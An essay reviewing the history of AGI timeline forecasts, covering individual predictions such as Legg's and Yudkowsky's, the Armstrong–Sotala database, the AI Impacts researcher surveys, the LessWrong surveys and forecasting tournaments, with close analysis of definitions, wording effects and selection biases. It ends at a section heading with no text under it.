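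Legg thought computing power would soon stop being the main obstacle to AGI, leaving algorithms as the remaining problem. He expected supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He thought neuroscientists were close to understanding how the brain learns from reward, but he doubted that their work on the cortex would help AGI designers for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would instead produce networks that could do in an AGI what the cortex does in the brain.

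Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected in the comments to the 90% range. He argued that other people with similar ability and knowledge would not all choose those eighteen years, so Legg needed to explain why they disagreed with him. Legg replied that very few people both followed theoretical neuroscience and thought about AGI, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they were probably unrepresentative. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with expertise in both fields, who disagreed very strongly. Legg hoped Tenenbaum was right, but doubted that cognitive science would do much for AGI. Shulman's objection will stand even if AGI arrives in 2028, because it concerns how narrow the range was, not where Legg centred it.

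At the end of 2011, Legg left his forecast unchanged, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. More recently, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Legg did not specify in 2009 which of these he meant by "roughly human level". His forecast has barely moved if he meant minimal AGI, but has slipped to between 2031 and 2034 if he meant full AGI.

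### Writers who declined to name a year

Yudkowsky, by contrast, stopped offering dates. He told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. His organisation, the Singularity Institute, became cautious too. In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, it told supporters that nobody could confidently say that AI was near or that it was far off, and advised them to widen their confidence intervals and plan accordingly.

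Yudkowsky (2021) attacked brain-based forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the date of AI depends indirectly on many causes, so a forecaster can get one of them right and still be far off on the date. Moravec, for example, had been nearly right about the speed of supercomputers. Yudkowsky also thought that naming particular years was bad for people's thinking, that any probabilities he put into words might be worse than his intuitions, and that timelines could harm people's mental health. He conceded that his behaviour implied a median date well before 2050.

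That concession shows the limits of not publishing a date. Anyone who makes plans has to act on some expectation, and others can't check it unless it is published. When cautious people decline to name a year, the published dates come mostly from people who are less cautious.

### The Singularity Institute's database

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the largest early collection of dated AI predictions. They searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year to compare them.

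Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, converted the predictions to single years himself. For a range he took the midpoint and rounded down, so Vinge's range became 2017, a year Vinge never named. If a person gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. He didn't adjust the dates of people who had predicted only superintelligence or only a partial AI, because there were few of either kind, in roughly equal numbers. For phrases like "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the speaker meant a range or an end date. AI Impacts notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that the method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the two speakers probably mean much the same thing.

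The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), reported a standard deviation of 26 years even after excluding every date beyond 2100. The predictions did cluster in one range, with 34 of the 95 (36%) putting AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A popular explanation is that a date twenty years away is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too far away to be proved wrong before the researcher's career ends.

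Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and learn quickly whether they were right, and neither condition holds for forecasting the first human-level AI. The data seemed to confirm this, because 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts had predicted that it would arrive in 16 to 25 years, and the two groups' dates looked similar.

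The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and exactly 62 of its entries were labeled "expert authority". The label apparently covered experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who gave an argument or a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, but the 2014 paper had already repeated the finding. The finding is not evidence either way on whether AI researchers forecast better than other people. The error does not affect the cluster at 16 to 25 years, which does not depend on who belongs in which group.

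Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the person's field. The table combines his percentages with AI Impacts' median dates.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

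The median for the 13 AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than the median for the 16 other AI researchers. The medians for futurists and for others are less useful for comparison because each comes from only six people. Some of the 18-year gap could exist because the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier, which AI Impacts did not check. Unlike Armstrong, AI Impacts recorded the first year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not. Someone who expected AI by 2020 but said only that it would exist in 2060 would be recorded as 2060, so people's real median dates may be earlier than those in the table.

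### Always twenty years away

AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries from the database and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. In this version, people writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits for AI, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI was only 0.13. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is 1.6% (0.5^6). Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, however, so a large change in expected waits would have been surprising.

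If forecasters were closing in on a fixed date, later ones should have given shorter waits. A steady wait of twenty years can be reasonable, though it may also be a habit. Suppose human-level AI needs an insight that somebody has a 3.4% chance of finding in any given year. The median wait is then twenty years, and it is still twenty years if nobody has found the insight a decade later. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish problems that can be solved by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from problems that need an insight, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take, but bad at predicting when an insight will come. The need for an insight can't justify a steady wait in forecasts calculated from hardware. Those forecasts assume that faster computers are all that is missing, so the wait should get shorter every year.

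### Kelly's charge

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, thought the dates reflected a wish to avoid death. Some of her colleagues hoped that a superhuman AI would work out how to copy their minds into computers before they died. For a talk in 1993, she compared the year in which each person expected such copying to be possible with the year in which that person would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every one of them. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, revived the idea in "The Maes-Garreau Point", a post on his blog, The Technium. The title also credits the journalist Joel Garreau.

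Kelly remarked that the dates seemed to fall just before the predictors' expected deaths, but he proposed a weaker law, that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. His own collection gives this law little support. Only half of the people in it expected to see the Singularity, even assuming that they would all live to 100. Under that assumption, any date in the next sixty years falls within a forty-year-old's lifetime.

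Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger claim, that dates cluster around the predictor's death. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 predictions, and 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If dates were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17% would fall in that range, so the dates hardly cluster there. AI Impacts compared predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait. If people were predicting their own rescue from death, a thirty-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a sixty-year-old about twenty, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

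These tests do not refute Kelly's weaker law, but the law can be explained without a fear of death. Most people under sixty who expect AI in about twenty years are predicting a date within their own lifetimes, whatever their reasons.

### Who publishes a date, and which dates last

People choose whether to state their predictions publicly, and those with exciting views or strong agendas may be more likely to do so. Consistent with this, AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements did. The comparison is rough. AI researchers' public statements had a median of 2051, against 2062 in a series of interviews, but AGI researchers gave slightly earlier dates in the interviews than in public. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) also suggests that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers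 in the first place, so even a perfect survey of the field would be biased toward optimism.

In the comments on his 2009 post, Legg said that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and never mentioned AGI in their papers, for fear that other academics would label them cranks. If they expected AGI about as soon as he did, the academic literature of the 2000s was missing some forecasts of early dates.

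People remember published dates selectively, and sometimes wrongly. Kelly's chart listed 2005 as Yudkowsky's prediction and 2004 as Bostrom's, but 2005 was Yudkowsky's wish, and 2004 was the earliest year in Bostrom's hardware calculation. Once those years had passed, both looked like failed forecasts of the Singularity. Dates that prove right can also mislead, because a few of 95 dates scattered over a century or more will land near the right year by luck. If AGI arrives in 2028, people will remember Legg's forecast, but they will also need the forgotten forecasts to judge how much he knew.

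### The spread in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, shortened his forecast in 2026. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he now expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the year as 2028, or possibly 2029.

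The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more sharply. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The latter comes close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

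Two weeks later Patel published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel's date and Erdil's are ten years apart, far less than the fifty-year gaps in the Singularity Institute's database. But their targets differ, and full automation may require more than matching the best experts, especially if it includes physical work. The two men may therefore disagree less about the speed of AI research than the ten-year gap suggests. Reporters and podcast listeners also already seek out the views of Hassabis, Patel and Erdil, while a researcher who expects AGI in 2090 has less reason to announce it.

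## Surveys of researchers and of the safety community

Surveys can reach researchers who don't publicise their forecasts, such as someone who expects AGI in 2090 and sees no reason to announce it. Asking similar people the same question a few years apart also shows whether opinion has changed. Few surveys of AI timelines allow that comparison, because most organisers wrote their own definition of the event being forecast and asked whoever was easy to reach. Two medians can therefore differ by twenty years even if nobody has changed their mind.

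### Researchers up to 2013

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near AI when a machine would have the intelligence of a human adult. According to AI Impacts, fewer than a third expected it by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest expected it later. The median respondent expected it to take fifty years, longer than the median in any of the surveys from 2007 to 2013 in the table below. The early dates that Simon and Good published were evidently not typical of the field.

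A dash in the table marks a response rate that AI Impacts does not list.

| Year | Who answered | Response rate | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Bainbridge: 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies | — | The computing power and knowledge exist to build a machine equivalent to the brain | 2085 |
| 2006 | AI@50: people at an AI conference | — | Computers can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | after 2056 |
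| 2007 | Klein: 888 people, probably futurists | — | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | 2030–2050 |
| 2009 | AGI-09: 21 people at an AGI conference | — | AI passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | Future of Humanity Institute: 35 people at a conference on AGI and its effects | 41% | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2011–12 | Kruel: 37 interviews, about half with AGI researchers | — | AI is roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 |
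| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom: 170 people in four groups | 10–65% | AI does most human jobs at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts: 352 authors from two conferences | 21% | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts: 738 authors from two conferences | 17% | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts: 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | The same | 2047 |

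In surveys before 2016, the groups with the most people from outside AI gave the latest dates. Bainbridge's respondents came from government, national laboratories, universities and companies. Few worked in AI, and many specialized in nanotechnology or biotechnology. The enthusiasts at AGI conferences gave earlier dates, but they also knew the problem best.

Enthusiasm for AGI doesn't explain all of the early dates, however. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups. The median date was 2040 among 72 people at AGI conferences, 2048 among 43 people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among 26 members of the Greek AI association. It was also 2040 among leading AI researchers, few of whom were likely to work on AGI. Only 29 of the 100 leading researchers polled replied, so those who thought the question foolish may have ignored it.

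Hanson, the economist who had argued with Moravec, asked experts about past progress instead of future dates. Over several years, he asked about ten of them how far their own specialty had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At 10% every twenty years, getting from nothing to human level would take 200 years. The method is attractive because people know their own past better than the future, but Hanson asked very few people, and only informally. AI Impacts included similar questions in its 2016 survey, and its initial results did not imply such long timelines.

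### Asking the same question again

In 2016 AI Impacts began to survey authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Their median for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061, about twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's median. This need not mean that researchers had become more pessimistic. Doing every task better than people is much harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, and the new sample had a smaller share of AGI enthusiasts. Surveys by other groups in 2018 and 2019 gave medians of 2068 and 2060 for similar events, as Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

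AI Impacts repeated its survey with almost the same questions in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results. The median forecast moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months", during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and rival companies released their own chatbots.

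The change between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys is the best evidence in any survey that AI researchers changed their minds. The wording of the question stayed the same. AI Impacts expanded the sample from two publication venues to six, but researchers who published in the four new venues held similar opinions to the others. The change also appears in the more cautious half of the 2023 sample, whose answers implied a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

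Respondents changed their dates for the distant event much more than their dates for the steps towards it. Both surveys asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Part of the contrast arises because near dates have less room to move. The contrast also suggests that many respondents had revised a general impression of how fast AI was moving, rather than adding up milestones to reach a date.

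### How the 2023 dates were worked out

The 2047 figure was calculated in several steps, and few respondents would recognise it as their own answer. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in the six venues during the previous year, and reports that 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses took part. To keep the survey short, the organisers randomly assigned respondents different questions, so 1,714 people answered the question about every task.

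Half of the respondents gave the probability that machines could do every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until they thought that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves year by year. The average probability reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

Respondents had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt scientific work, and to judge when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone used them. A forecaster who sees a high chance of war or a deliberate halt to AI research could accept 2047 as an answer and still expect the machines to arrive much later.

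The answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. People who were given probabilities and asked to name years gave a combined wait of 17 years, or 2040. People who were given years and asked to name probabilities gave 34 years, or 2057. The organisers assigned people to the two versions at random, so the 17-year gap isn't due to who was in each group. It is larger than the 13-year change that made the survey famous. Grace and her co-authors don't know which version gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally to get the 2047 date.

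### Every task or every occupation

Another 774 people estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do them better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, or very nearly. Careful forecasters who have stable opinions and report them should therefore give about the same date for the automation of all tasks and of all occupations. The survey answers differ, most clearly before any fitting or averaging. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 30% chance that machines could do every task within 20 years, but a 2% chance that they could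 do every occupation in that time.

Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations in 2016 and 2022, so one unusual sample does not explain it. They do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does. Some people may have estimated when employers would actually replace their workers, even though the question about occupations told them not to.

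Their remaining suggestion is that the preceding questions influenced the answers. Before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers separately, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the job hardest to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). As people in a computing field, they apparently found it easiest to see the difficulties in work like their own.

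Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, which rules out the explanation that those asked about occupations were more sceptical to begin with. The same population gives a date in the 2040s when asked about tasks and in the 2110s when asked about occupations, so neither date should be called "what AI researchers think". In practice the date for tasks has been treated that way because, as Adamczewski found, journalists and other writers have reported it far more widely. A reader who knows only that date will think researchers expect full automation much sooner than the answers about occupations suggest.

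The gap matters less for comparisons over time, because the answers to both questions moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. The direction of change is safer to rely on than either date.

### What an average does to disagreement

A small shift in opinion could have caused the 48-year change in the date for occupations. Suppose that 49 people in a hundred are certain that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2050, and the other 51 are certain that this will take until 2500. The average probability then stays at 49% from 2050 until 2500, when it passes 50%. If two of the 51 change sides, the average passes 50% in 2050.

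On the questions about occupations, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who put the probability near zero for 2080 and 2100, and another who put it near one. When opinion is split like that, the date at which the average reaches 50% reflects hardly anyone's view, and it can shift by decades if a few people change their minds. Answers about tasks also varied widely, but they didn't form two clusters. Among respondents who named the year when they thought the chance would reach 50%, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

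The researchers seem not to have realised how much their forecasts differed. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

Adamczewski summarizes the answers differently, combining those about tasks with those about occupations and taking the median probability at each year instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He would prefer that people quote only the 20% and 80% dates. He also reports that a quarter of respondents gave a probability below 1% for 2048, while another quarter gave one above 60%. His 50% date is 26 years later than the published one for tasks, though both come from the same survey. He is fairly confident that combining the two questions is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the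 median is a better average than the mean.

### Who answered

Most of the people invited did not take part, which would bias the results if they expected different dates from those who did. AI Impacts tried to prevent such bias by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the subject vaguely, as "the future of AI progress". Katja Grace, the lead organiser, reports in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit at the questions about extinction.

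The organisers could measure one bias that affects the dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part, and they expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for this bias alone would therefore give a slightly earlier date.

A more common complaint is that people worried about AI were keener to answer. But only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which is too few to decide the result. It also means that most respondents, though experts on building AI systems, had no special interest in the subject of the question. Many were probably estimating the date of human-level AI for the first time, which would help to explain why small changes in wording changed their answers so much.

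AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but had not published the results by the end of October 2025.

### A newer panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has since surveyed a different group that includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held in April and May 2026.

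Its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. This gives the question a clear test, but it may make the forecast dates some years later, since experts could argue for a while about whether a system qualifies.

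The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. If it did happen by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The 2050 date should be quoted with that condition, because the overall median is later. A forecaster with these beliefs reaches an overall probability of 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and a median date of 2047.

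The gap between 2050 and the AI Impacts survey's 2047 is not evidence that experts' expectations moved three years later, because the two dates rest on different definitions, conditions and kinds of expert. A question the panel answered twice suggests that expectations moved earlier. In the summer of 2025 the Institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. It asked again nine months later and compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had taken part both times. The experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these were the same people, new members cannot have caused the rise. In the AI Impacts and LessWrong surveys, changes in who responded cannot be ruled out in this way.

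### The LessWrong surveys

The LessWrong surveys are the longest record of what the safety community's readers expected. The first, in 2009, had 166 respondents, whose median date for the Singularity was 2067. In 2011 the median was 2080. The question changed little for over a decade after that, but the number of respondents rose and fell sharply.

| Year | People who took the survey | Dates given for the Singularity |
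|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | median 2067 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | median 2080, middle half 2050 to 2150 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | a quarter gave 2150 or later |
| 2013 | 1,636 | a quarter gave 2150 or later |
| 2014 | 1,503 | a quarter gave 2150 or later |
| 2016 | 3,083 | a quarter gave 2150 or later |
| 2022 | 186 | median earlier than three quarters of the 2016 answers |
| 2023 | 558 | median 2040, middle half 2033 to 2060 |

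The first change, from 2067 to 2080, lengthened the expected wait from 58 years to 69, but this may not mean that any reader became more doubtful. The survey had grown more than sixfold, mostly with newcomers, and in 2011 people with weaker ties to the forum gave later dates. An influx of less committed readers could therefore have produced much the same result even if the readers of 2009 had kept their opinions. The answers also bunched at round numbers such as 2100, so a few people could shift the median by several years.

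The late dates given in the 2011 survey count against Kelly's idea that people predict wonders within their own lifetimes. The median respondent was 25, and American life tables gave a 25-year-old about 52 more years, to 2063. The median date for the Singularity was 2080, 17 years later. Respondents who hoped to live much longer than average could still have expected to see it.

In 2012 the organisers clarified the question by asking for the year that the Singularity was equally likely to come before or after, "conditional on the Singularity occurring". This condition should have made the answers earlier, if it changed them at all, but the latest quarter of answers still began at 2150 in 2012 and in every survey up to 2016. The clarification evidently made little difference to the late answers, perhaps because most people had already been assuming the Singularity would occur, and 2150 is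 a convenient number to choose.

The community's dates moved earlier between 2016 and 2022. More than half of the answers in 2022 were earlier than three quarters of the answers in 2016. The organiser of the later surveys had no data from two small rounds in 2017 and 2020, so it is unclear whether the change was gradual or sudden, or how much of it came before ChatGPT. By 2023 the median date was 2040, a wait of 17 years, compared with 69 years in the 2011 survey.

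### New opinions or new members?

The organiser found that the versions of the question differed only in their instructions on when to leave it blank, so the wording cannot explain this change.

A change in who took the survey is a more plausible explanation for the earlier dates in 2022. That year's survey had 186 respondents, 6% of the number in 2016, and a larger share of them had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's early posts. In 2011, committed readers had given earlier dates than others. The survey may have lost casual readers and kept the people who had always expected the Singularity soon.

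Response bias alone could explain the earlier dates in the 2022 survey only if it were very strong. If nobody had changed their mind, the quarter of respondents who gave the earliest dates in 2016 would have needed to be three times as likely to answer as everyone else to make up half of the 2022 sample. The 2023 survey had three times as many respondents as the 2022 one, and its median was still 2040.

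The forum had also attracted more people who worked on AI, who rose from about 4% of respondents in 2011 to nearly 16% in 2023. If the additional 12% had all given very early dates and everyone else had answered as in 2011, the new median would have been the year by which 43% of the 2011 answers fell, in the early 2070s. The actual median was 2040, so the influx of AI workers can account for only a fraction of the forty-year change.

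Most of the change must therefore reflect a difference in opinion between the 2016 and 2023 respondents, but individuals may not have changed their minds. Of those who said in 2023 how long they had been in the community, 55% had found it within the previous five years. They could not have answered the 2016 survey, and many may never have held the later dates. The community's expectations could have shifted because members learned something, or because people who already expected AI soon joined and stayed. The organisers did not follow the same people over time, so they could not separate these two explanations.

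AI researchers brought their expected dates forward by over a decade between 2022 and 2023, as AI systems improved. The question was the same in both years, and the group's membership was fairly stable. LessWrong readers watched the same progress, which makes it easier to believe that many of them did change their minds.

### Other polls of the community

The 2023 LessWrong survey also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. The median answer was 2030, with half of the answers between 2026 and 2035. The question didn't include the word "all" before "intellectual tasks", and 31 of the 425 people who answered gave 2023 or an earlier year. Some of them argued that GPT could already do this. Leaving out all 31 does not change the median, but other respondents may also have had a fairly low standard in mind.

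In late 2025 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum copied two of the LessWrong questions into polls there. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* reports a median of 2035 for expert intellectual tasks and 2038.5 for the Singularity. The first date is five years later than LessWrong's 2030, but this doesn't establish that effective altruists expected AGI later than LessWrong readers did, because the LessWrong answers were two years old and put the Singularity slightly later, in 2040. The two groups differed mostly in how long they seemed to expect the step from expert tasks to the Singularity to take, which was ten years on LessWrong and three and a half on the Effective Altruism Forum.

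Even that difference is uncertain, because subtracting one median from another does not give the wait that a typical person expects. Respondents also estimated when the world would "get crazy", for example through mass unemployment or explosive growth. The median date for this was about a year after the median date for AGI, but comparing each person's own two answers gave a gap of about three years.

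Voters had to choose from 21 positions on a scale, which included 2032, 2035 and 2037 but no years in between, so the median had to be a year on the scale or midway between two of them. Voting was optional, and the author suspected that effective altruists who worked on AI had been more likely to vote and that the whole membership would have given later dates. One commenter put the chance of AGI by 2035 far below one in 10,000 and doubted that anyone could name a median year. He generated two random years, 2158 and 2083, and asked what method he could use to tell which was the better guess.

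People who follow AI forecasting closely gave earlier dates. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions about the coming year in AI from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, which described the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals, half expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

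In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit on existential risk asked people who lead or shape the field in what year they thought the chance of AGI would reach 50%. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median answer was 2033, half fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. AGI here meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. One respondent's answer would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs.

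Critics of the survey objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one circle of opinion. Even a broader guest list would have left a selection effect, because people who think AGI is a century away have little reason to spend their careers preventing the disaster it might cause, and so seldom become leaders of the field. The median of 2033 therefore describes what the people who run safety organisations expect, which helps explain their decisions, but it is weak evidence for the date itself.

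### Forecasting platforms and the 2022 tournament

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from people who choose to practise prediction into one estimate for each question. Hadshar records that on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, its median date was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a stronger form. In the latest survey of AI researchers at the time, the date for machines that could do every task was 2060. Early dates were therefore already common among amateur forecasters who followed AI, so the public success of ChatGPT cannot have first persuaded them.

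On the same day, the Forecasting Research Institute ended a four-month tournament in which it had asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments. One question was when a single AI system would pass four tests. The system would have to keep up a two-hour conversation without hostile judges recognising it as a machine, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

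The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046. Many of these experts specialised in other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, but the nine AI specialists also had a median of 2046. With so few of them, inviting a couple of different people could have changed that figure. Metaculus had one question with easier tests than the tournament's and one with harder tests, which implies that its users would have put the tournament's version between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' median was at least twenty years later.

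As participants discussed the questions during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for the four tests shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI specialists grew by 35%. Those who expected AI sooner pointed to recent progress and the chance that larger models would keep improving. Those who expected it later thought that new breakthroughs might be necessary, that training data might run out and that forecasters such as Kurzweil had been wrong before. The superforecasters may have converged because they had found the strongest argument, or because they had learned to trust one another's judgement on a subject few of them knew much about. Their forecasting record came mainly from short-term questions about politics and economics.

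The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on the definition of AGI. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants about AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world to a similar degree. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. That is consistent with a date of 2060 for passing four tests only if passing them would leave a great deal of human work still to automate. Other answers were inconsistent with one another. The median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though the later period includes the earlier one. About 26% of the superforecasters thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

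Some good forecasters favoured earlier dates. In January 2023, Samotsvety, another forecasting group, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. It defined AGI as a system that could pass for human when questioned by a very capable person with access to experts. The forecast came less than three months after the tournament ended, though ChatGPT had appeared in between.

By 2026, superforecasters no longer appeared more sceptical than experts. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median date was 14 years later than the experts'. In the Institute's spring 2026 round, it was three years earlier, 2047 compared with 2050. The question and the panel had changed, so comparing either group's two dates does not show whether its members changed their minds. Comparing the two groups within each round is fairer because both answered the same question.

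### Researchers and the safety community compared

In the early 2010s, the people most associated with worry about superintelligence expected it later than many AI experts did. LessWrong readers gave a median of 2080 for the Singularity in 2011. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040 for AI that could do most human jobs, and even the Greek AI association, which gave the latest date of their four groups, said 2050. The Singularity is a higher bar than human-level AI, but that explains the whole gap only if LessWrong readers expected some forty years between the two. Such a long delay fits badly with the idea of a machine that rapidly improves itself, which was how many of them had heard of the subject.

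By 2023 the order had reversed, and LessWrong readers expected earlier dates than AI researchers did. The readers gave 2030 for AI that could do expert intellectual tasks and 2040 for the Singularity, while the researchers gave 2047 for AI that could do every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The difference was about as large in 2026, when the leaders at the February summit gave 2033 for AGI and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050, on the condition that AGI arrived this century. The leaders' definition included physical jobs and the experts' did not. Automating physical jobs as well should take longer, so the gap would be larger if both groups had used the same definition.

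The reversal probably came more from how the two groups responded to the same events than from selection. LessWrong's median moved forty years earlier between 2011 and 2023. The researchers' median date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, when AI learned to write fluent text and beat the best human players at Go. Selection no doubt keeps the safety community's dates earlier than other people's, because people who doubt the importance of superintelligence have little reason to join. But that was already true of LessWrong in 2011, so selection would have to have become much stronger to reverse the order by itself.

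## How the forecasts have turned out

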